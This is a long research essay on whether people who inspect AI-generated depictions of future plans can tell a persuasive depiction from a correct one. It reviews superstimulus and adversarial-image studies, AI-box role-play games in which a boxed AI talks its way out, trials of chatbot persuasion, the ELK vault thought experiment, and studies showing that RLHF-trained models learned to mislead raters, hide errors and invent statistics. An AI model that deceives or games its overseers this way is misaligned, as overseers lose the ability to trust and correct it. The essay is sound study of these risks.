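In an online discussion of Armstrong's siren worlds, one participant suggested searching for the image that a classifier, a program trained to label photographs, scores most highly as a cat. If that image looked like a cat, the participant reasoned, perhaps the future that scores highest on a learned standard would also be good. Another participant had seen such images and said they usually looked like mutant cats with three faces and five eyes.

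The likely reason resembles peak shift. In the photographs used for training, a patch that looked like a cat's eye was good evidence of a cat. No photograph showed an animal with five eyes, so the program had no chance to learn that five is too many. A search for the highest score will then keep adding eyes as long as each one raises the score.

This is good evidence that a learned standard can work well on ordinary examples and still fail on the example that scores highest. It would apply quite directly if an AI trained on human approvals judged the futures. It is weaker evidence about human inspectors, who might have a better grasp of what a good future is than the classifier had of what a cat is. The test also relied on people who could see that the cat was wrong because their idea of a cat didn't come from the program. An inspector looking at the depiction that best exploits her own judgement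 may have no independent standard to check it against.

The images that most excite a human visual system may look far less strange. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used models of individual people's brain responses to generate images that should strongly activate a chosen brain region. The search produced recognisable faces for a region that responds to faces, and buildings and natural scenes for one that responds to places. If the same holds for depictions of futures, the inspector would see an unusually lovely town, with nothing as obviously wrong as a fifth eye to warn her.

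### Images optimised against brains

Neuroscientists have tested whether optimisation can find images that activate a real visual system unusually strongly. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial neural network that models the primate visual system to design images that strongly activated chosen sites in the brains of macaque monkeys. That year, Ponce and colleagues used neurons' responses to guide a generative network towards images that strongly activated those neurons.

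Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, achieved something similar with small changes to ordinary photographs. On the first day, they showed a macaque thousands of images and recorded the responses of about ten sites high in its visual system. Overnight, they fitted a network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs so that particular sites would respond more. The next day, they showed the monkey the originals and the altered versions, each for a tenth of a second.

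Across experiments in three monkeys, activity at a site typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, where about 4 standard deviations cover a site's whole normal range. One site had produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The altered photographs were superstimuli for that site in the plain sense that it responded more strongly to them, on average, than to any of the originals.

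The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the naked eye. Gaziv and colleagues didn't test whether the monkeys perceived or did anything differently, and they suggest that many states of this brain area may correspond to the same perception. The network predicted larger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed.

### Images that change what people report

The first experiments with people used adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes designed to make a neural network mislabel them. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that such changes could also influence people who saw the images only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence of this influence.

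Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They altered photographs of animals, guided by a neural network made robust by training on images altered to fool it. They showed the photographs online to 119 people, for 200 milliseconds per photograph. The participants then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

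The largest change the team focused on measured 30, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. With changes of that size, around 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect on people when they were designed with an ordinary network or made by blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. The disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

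Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether people and networks respond to the same things in these images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak, varied between people, and dropped to near chance in experiments that controlled for details such as which labels people could choose from. The 2023 results partly reconcile these findings by suggesting that agreement depends heavily on which network was used to design the image. The better a network models human vision, the more the changes it finds affect people.

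It is debatable whether the 2023 participants made a mistake. The experimenters counted "cat" as an error because the picture had started as a dog, but the network had added features that people recognise as a cat's, so someone who sees a cat is arguably describing the picture correctly. The experiment shows that a small change to a picture can make people see something else in it, and that a machine can find that change without data from the people who will look at the picture.

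### Does it work on feelings?

Approving a future is more like having a feeling about a scene than naming an animal, and two recent experiments come closer to that. Chen and colleagues also generated images to activate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, by optimising 65 photographs that should leave it at its average level of activity. The results were mostly human faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles. Six new volunteers then viewed these images in a brain scanner, along with four other sets of 65.

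The optimised images activated the amygdala more than the photographs they had started from, but not more than the 65 photographs, out of 72,000, that the model predicted would activate it most (p = 0.870). By the definition of a superstimulus, this is a negative result, though an experiment with six people could have missed a modest difference. The images designed to quieten the amygdala did no better than ordinary photographs either.

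*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) optimised images directly for how people said they felt. Ten participants rated each image from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). A program used the ratings to estimate what each person would like and generated new images for them to rate. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

A presenter could run the same loop on an inspector, and here it needed only a rating scale. But the final images were only mildly pleasant, and the reported rise compares later images with earlier ones, so some of it might have happened without any optimisation. A program that simply showed each person more of what they had already liked might also have done as well. The experiment shows that the loop can run on real people with ordinary equipment, but not that it can produce more pleasant images than a good photo editor could.

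### From a glance to a verdict

All of these experiments measured a quick response to a single picture. Allowing 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference, which suggests that haste alone doesn't explain the effect. But a mayor who spends a morning on a forecast has more than 10,000 times as long. She can also look at other scenes, ask how many people live on the street she was shown, and discuss it with someone. To change her verdict, a first impression would have to last through all of that. It might do so by influencing which questions she asks, but none of these studies tested this.

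People, presumably unlike gull chicks, can also know that something is a superstimulus and act on that knowledge. Most people who enjoy a candy bar don't conclude that it is healthy. Yudkowsky argued that this ability is limited and takes effort, because it evolved to deal with weaker temptations. A commenter on his essay had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he strongly suspected he would become addicted. Another argued that people who find candy too tempting can work somewhere without a vending machine. Both remedies rely on avoiding the temptation, but an inspector can't avoid the depictions because her job is to examine them.

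Discounting also requires her to notice the exaggeration and to know how much to discount. The people in the deepfake experiments knew that the confession was fake, and most of them still used it. People would notice an exaggeration as crude as a cat with five eyes, but they might mistake an unusually lovely town for an unusually good plan. The most worrying case would be a change that nobody notices but that strongly affects people's verdicts, and no experiment here has found one. The almost invisible changes in the 2025 study strongly affected monkeys' neurons, but their effects on what the monkeys perceived are unknown. The changes that made people report a different animal had to be visible enough to look like that animal.

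Individual differences limit what a single depiction can do. In Chen and colleagues' study, the best images for the face region of two people featured young children, while another person's showed groups of adults interacting. These results are suggestive at best, because they were predictions from models of eight people's brains. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes how to generate images on which people disagree, using a network's boundary between two categories, and how to fit the network to individuals with limited data. A depiction tuned to the average person may therefore leave many inspectors unmoved. But a presenter with only one inspector, and a record of what she has approved before, can use these differences to tailor a depiction to her.

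### An experiment that would connect them

Researchers could test the idea directly by combining these methods with the mock trials described earlier, in which the experimenters knew the right answer. They would write a set of town plans, simulate each one and record how its residents fared. One group of people would judge ordinary films of the plans, and the researchers would train a model to predict those judgements. For each plan, they would then search for the rendering with the highest predicted approval, while keeping every stated fact the same.

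New participants would give a verdict on one rendering of each plan. One group would see a plain film and a second would see the optimised one. A third would see the best of a large number of ordinary films, because Chen and colleagues' result shows that comparing an optimised image only with its starting point can be misleading. A fourth would see a film altered as much as the optimised one, but in directions that are irrelevant according to the model. Within each group, some people would have to answer after ten seconds, while others would have an hour and could ask questions.

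A superstimulus would raise approval above even the best ordinary film, for bad plans as well as good ones, and the difference would remain after an hour of questions. If the difference disappeared, the effect would count as one of the quick perceptual effects. The researchers could also vary how long the search runs to see whether approval keeps climbing or levels off slightly above the ordinary films, as peak shift would predict.

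The experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect a rise in approval from 50% to 55%, if each person judged one plan. Even if the optimised film only tied with the best ordinary one, presenters would still benefit, because they could have a film as persuasive as the best in a large library for every plan, including the bad ones.

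## What do AI-boxing games and trials of AI persuasion show?

AI boxing means cutting a possibly dangerous system off from the world except for one channel, usually text, through which it answers questions. A presenter that can only show films to an inspector is in a kind of box too. The standard argument against relying on a box is that the people reading the answers are outside it. They have hands, passwords and budgets, so a system that can get them to do something doesn't need to be able to do it itself. Yudkowsky wrote in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that "human beings are not secure systems", since people often can't hold out even against other people. One commenter pointed out that an oracle can obviously act on the world by giving advice.

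Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the argument into a small model. In the model, an oracle chooses among possible answers. At least one would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which earns it the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle will give that answer. The conclusion depends on whether such an answer exists and whether the system could find it. Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't claim to know, but they assumed the worst because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. The equivalent assumption about depictions is that some rendering of a bad plan would get it approved.

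### The games

Yudkowsky tried to support the argument with a role-playing game. One player is a boxed AI, the other is a gatekeeper who can release it, and they type to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and both released him. If they hadn't, he would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the later rules, under which the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.

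Yudkowsky reported that he got out both times. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he later played three more games and lost two. Other people have played the game with mixed results. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, for example, the AI player didn't get out.

In a July 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky said he was keeping the conversations secret because he didn't want people to read them and conclude that they would have resisted. That is a reasonable worry, but the secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers were unusually easy to persuade or had understood the game differently.

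The five gatekeepers were people interested enough to play, not a random sample. Even if they had been, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. If the reports are honest, they show that someone who sets out to keep an AI in its box can be talked into releasing it. They are very weak evidence of how often that would happen, or of whether it would happen to someone who believed that a release had real consequences.

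### An open adversary and an apparent forecast

Depictions, like answers, can act through the people who read them. The games, however, are much less like an inspection. A gatekeeper knows that the other player wants to get out, and only has to stick to an answer chosen before the game starts. An inspector has to be willing to approve some plans, because a procedure that rejects every plan is useless. She may also mistake a depiction for a forecast when the system has chosen it to win her over.

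*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) suggests how much that last difference could matter. In its experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier chatbots had been persuasive about them. All of them used the same chatbot and knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

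The label probably failed because 98–99% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI. The instructions told them something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the instructions worked, but vaguely knowing that a campaign was behind the chatbot clearly wasn't enough.

Not every warning works this well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards particular products. Some participants read beforehand that it would promote certain items and saw a "Sponsored" label next to those items, but this seemed to protect them little. When the researchers later revealed what the chatbot had done, the share of people who kept the book they had chosen fell by only about 5 percentage points.

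### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of controlled trials of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

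Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training associated with an extra 1.6 points of opinion change. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that the wider evidence on such tailoring is mixed, with some studies finding that it helps and other large ones finding little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

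One of the training methods was a small version of the search for appealing depictions. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and brought a small one up to the level of a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for selection to help much. The gain from selecting among the mayor's 1,000 plans also depended on how much the plans varied.

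The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it did better than storytelling or appeals to the person's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

An automated checker that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

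The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A presenter required to tell the truth might therefore keep most of its persuasive power, as long as it could find enough true claims to support its side.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

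| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion change, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

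The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and could win £1,000. No individual persuader in the first two studies did reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The share of people who switch sides is closer to a yes-or-no verdict than an average shift in opinion is, though some people would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion.

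The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds to reply. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

In a separate study, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

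### Smaller effects and failures

These results may not hold in every setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages by language models and by people, and found practically no difference on average (standardised effect 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied a lot between studies. The average difference may be so small partly because a single message gives an AI less chance to use its speed. This would fit the expert trials, where the AI also did no better than people when it had to write like them.

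It is unclear how much more persuasive an AI is when it can answer back. In the 2025 trials, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) found no significant difference between messages and conversations among 915 American adults. Both raised people's intention to take a stool test by more than 12 points, compared with 7.5 for leaflets written by experts, but neither did better than the leaflets for colonoscopy. A film of a future can't answer questions either, so these results suggest it would lose some persuasive power but probably not most of it.

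In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a tougher comparison to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the main difference between the groups was the AI. On public policy, the AI changed beliefs more often than the cards did and got more people to commit to signing a petition, but it made no detectable difference to donations. On health, it made no detectable difference to what people agreed to do, and one version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure.

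### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trials, about 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the expert trials, 2,782 participants answered again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity study, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

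The fading is reassuring about elections, where months may pass between a conversation and a vote, but less so about inspections, because a plan can start the day after inspectors approve it. The fading also doesn't show that people were persuaded for bad reasons, since they forget good arguments too.

### Through information or around it?

The link between claims and persuasion is weaker evidence than it seems that these systems work by informing people. Across 13 groups in the expert trials, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, but the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants could also hardly tell when a partner was saying false things. Their sense that the partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

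Someone who can't check a claim but knows that most such claims are true should give it some weight, even if it turns out to be false. The bigger mistake is to ignore how the speaker chose its claims, as the mayor could with the three thriving households. The disclosure experiment suggests that many people make this mistake. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but people who knew its instructions moved half as far as those who didn't. The informational benchmark implies that they should have moved less than the others, but nobody can say whether 6.3 points was the right amount, because some of them may have discounted good arguments out of dislike for the campaign.

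Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case they would be persuaded by the length rather than the information. A film could persuade in the same way if viewers count each convincing detail of a street as another point in the plan's favour.

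Openly manipulative tactics didn't clearly increase an AI's influence on people. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of their AI to use tactics such as guilt and fear, and gave another the same hidden goal without telling it to manipulate. In conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two had similar effects on people. The first version did better on one measure of belief in finance and on both in health, so the tactics may work better on some topics.

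Information seems to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at producing signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the techniques. Across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05), although with so few versions the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

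The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it got signatures mostly from people who did. Approving a plan is an act, like signing a petition, so a presenter might get approval from an inspector who already leans towards the plan without changing what she believes about it.

### The missing trial

In nearly all of these experiments, an AI argued for an assigned position, and people responded with an opinion, a signature or a small sum of money. No experiment had an AI choose forecasts and depict them for an official with authority to approve a plan. The trials mostly concerned political questions without an agreed answer, so they couldn't show whether people ended up closer to the truth.

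Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. They asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 about a real decision they were facing, such as whether to study law or medicine. Some then talked to an AI-made version of themselves, 30 years older, that had supposedly lived with one of the options. It had an aged face and a copy of their own voice. Others met one future self for each option, and some of these also met a third who had taken a path the system had invented. A comparison group only imagined their futures.

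People who met a single future self tended to move towards the option that self had taken, while those who met two switched in both directions. When the system added an option of its own, more people chose something they hadn't been considering. Participants said they valued what the avatars told them about achievement and purpose more than how realistic they looked, although people don't always know what persuaded them.

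These participants had the authority to decide, and the system chose which futures to show them. But the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, participants were deciding only about their own lives, and the designers wanted to help them reflect rather than to win approval for a particular option. The avatars were invented characters, not forecasts, so the experiment can't show whether the people who changed their minds chose better.

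## Can an inspector tell a compelling depiction from a correct one?

The mayor watches a film of her town in 2060, moved twenty miles inland, and approves the move. Suppose the plan is bad because the wells at the new site will run dry by 2045. The film may have left out the wells, in which case she lacked a fact that someone could have shown her. Or she may have had the groundwater figures but lacked the skill to interpret them, and an afternoon with a hydrologist might have kept her from approving the move.

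The mayor also can't compare the depiction with the real outcome, which nobody will know until long after she has left office. A doctor who misreads scans hears about some of the patients later and can improve. Without such feedback, the mayor can't learn from her mistakes, and nobody else can work out how often she makes them.

### What a convincing depiction is worth

The reliability of the inspector's approval depends on how often she makes mistakes. Suppose one plan in ten is good. Depictions of good plans convince her 80% of the time (the rest fail to convince her for reasons such as culture shock), and depictions of bad plans convince her 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 plans, she approves 80 good ones and 180 bad ones. A plan she approves therefore has a 31% chance of being good, up from 10% before she inspected it. She is useful as a first filter, but most of the plans she approves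 are still bad.

Suppose the presenter gets better at rendering, and bad plans now convince the inspector 75% of the time. The same 80 good plans convince her, along with 675 bad ones, so the chance that a convincing plan is good falls to 11%. A plan picked at random would have a 10% chance of being good.

| Good plans that convince her | Bad plans that convince her | Chance that a convincing plan is good | Chance that an unconvincing plan is good |
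|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 75% | 11% | 8% |
| 99% | 75% | 13% | 0.4% |

The ratio between the first two columns determines how much a convincing depiction raises the odds that the plan is good. A ratio of 80 to 20 multiplies the odds by four, while a ratio of 80 to 75 multiplies them by only 1.07. The last row shows that rendering the good plans better too would hardly help, because the bad plans that convince her would still vastly outnumber the good ones.

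Being convinced may feel the same to her in every row. If she believes she is in the second row but is in the third, she will think a plan has a 31% chance when it has 11%. To find out which row she is in, she would need a set of plans that she had judged and somebody had later checked.

### The camera problem

Showing her more won't necessarily supply the missing facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained why with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for its owners to follow. They can watch the diamond through a camera, so they build the system like this:

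1. A predictor learns what the camera will show after any sequence of actions.
2. People watch some of the predicted videos and say how good each one looks.
3. A second model learns to imitate their judgements.
4. The AI searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video would get the best judgement, and carries it out.

One sequence of actions might stop the thief. Another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted videos look the same, and both are correct, because the predictor forecasts only what the camera will show, and in either case it will show a diamond.

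This problem differs from the selection and rendering that earlier sections described. Even if the presenter chose its scenes at random, left them unedited and added no music, the film would still mislead the mayor if the plan itself included staging the town for visitors. The film predicts what a visitor with a camera would see in 2060. A plan that makes the whole town pleasant might therefore produce much the same film as one that improves only the streets where visitors go.

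One remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues thought this was worth doing but didn't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors. They also thought it unnecessarily dangerous to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

They hoped to question the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. So developers could train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from those calculations. People would supply the right answers in cases where they could see everything that happened, and hope that its answers would stay truthful in cases where they couldn't.

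Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's view of the situation into terms people understand, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a theft is invisible on camera, the translator reports it and the simulator says nothing was stolen. If the people labelling the easy cases ever make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

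The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one way to tell the simulator from the translator. If the video is the same, the simulator gives the same answer whether or not the diamond is there, while the translator's answer changes. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a reporter could earn that reward by adding random variation to its answers.

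All of this assumes that the predictor has information about the staging, which it might not for a town in 2060. A model trained on films of towns might learn that cheerful streets usually follow from certain policies without representing anything about the wells. Questioning it would then add nothing, even if it answered honestly.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The vault is a thought experiment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved what happens in a mathematical model of RLHF when raters can't see everything. In their model, the rater sees some consequence of the system's behaviour, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever behaviour seems to have the higher value on that belief. Training then maximises apparent value, which can differ from true value in either direction:

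apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training settles on a system that isn't truly the best, and the truly best one isn't among those that look best to the rater. The chosen system must then have a higher apparent value than the best one and a lower true value. By the equation, the rater must overestimate the chosen system more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

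Either failure could occur in the mayor's town. Suppose the best plan is worth 10 points but looks worth 8, because its main virtue is a set of drains that nobody will see. A system trained on her approval might offer a plan worth 6 that looks worth 9, with handsome streets over rotten pipes, which would be deceptive inflation. Or it might offer the good drains with an expensive visitor centre to explain them, which would be overjustification. That plan would be worth 9 and look worth 9. Overjustification can be hard to object to because the mayor ends up better informed, even though the visitor centre costs more than the information is worth.

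Being more suspicious doesn't reliably help. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. In one example, missing output might mean that the assistant skipped a step, or that it tried, failed and hid the error message. If the rater doesn't suspect hiding enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In another, a successful installation prints nothing by default. If the rater is too suspicious of missing output, the assistant learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. In small simulations, the level of suspicion at which the assistant switched behaviours matched the theory almost exactly.

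Knowing what the rater could see helps more. Lang and colleagues added this knowledge to the learning procedure and tested it on four cases in which ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The new procedure found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, two different outcomes always looked identical to the rater, so no analysis of her ratings could show which she would have preferred.

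They also note that true and apparent value would be equal if the rater knew exactly how the system behaved, knew how the world would respond and reasoned perfectly. But she could then give correct feedback without looking at anything.

The theorem doesn't show how far apparent and true value will diverge, or how often training will pick the wrong system. Finding out requires testing real raters.

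### Did training mislead real raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could recognize correct outputs on tasks with known answers. The researchers trained small language models, now several generations old, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. In the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

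The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. The reading task used two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate an answer. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because Wen and colleagues had noticed that people checking programs tend to write a few simple tests.

| Task | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
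|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The raters did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

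If bad town plans fooled the mayor as often as wrong programs fooled these students, and good plans still convinced her 80% of the time, the chance that a convincing plan is good would fall from 23% to 16%. That loss still matters, but it is much smaller than the fall from 31% to 11%.

The trained models used methods like those of a person who presents evidence selectively. Before training, their wrong arguments often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent, included well-chosen quotes from the passage, and sometimes contained invented statistics that raters found authoritative. The trained model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on testing them, and wrong programs would pass every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it improved at the task, and its remaining errors misled people far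 less often.

A later re-examination of the original code weakens the conclusion about ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the ICLR Blogposts site, reports that during training for the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. As a result, the language model could only learn how to sound right.

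Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading set-ups by giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they put the missing-information faults back but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy remained close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the original result depended on more than those faults. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short.

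Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on their users' reactions. They dispute how much the 2024 figures show about standard training. Their case is strong, because a developer who can give the reward model the passage will do so.

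But no reward model can be given a record of what happens in 2060. If raters judge depictions of distant futures and a presenter learns from their judgements, the presenter will be in roughly the position that Chandna and colleagues considered unrealistic, because its judge can assess how a claim sounds but can't look up whether it is true. The original experiment may be a poor model of training on reading questions but a fairly good model of training on depictions of futures. Even so, the mayor will have less to check against than the experiment's human raters, who had three minutes with the relevant passage.

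### Do time, tools and expertise help?

Wen and colleagues didn't vary their raters' skill or time, which would have been the most direct test, but their answer key suggests that more time helps. The "correct" answers in the reading task are those that three to five people agreed on without a time limit. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read properly in three minutes. If people with more time didn't do better, their answers couldn't serve as the standard for judging the raters.

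The programming task shows the value and limits of tools. Students could run the programs, and a few quick tests usually exposed the untrained model's errors. But training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so simple tests stopped exposing the trained model's errors. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and its errors were easier to spot. The full sets, which people had written without time pressure and which averaged 34 tests per problem, still exposed errors that simple tests missed.

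An automatic lie detector, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did even worse. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

Evidence on expertise comes mainly from forecasting, where nobody was optimising a depiction to mislead the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, predicted risks to humanity and related trends. On the 38 questions with known answers so far, a sample of educated members of the public scored below the typical participant by as much as the 3rd percentile is below the 50th. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate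 by about another standard deviation. Yet individual participants did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

Specialists may help more in some fields than in others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Given a random pair of countries, one that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would have rated the first as more likely to do so about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists.

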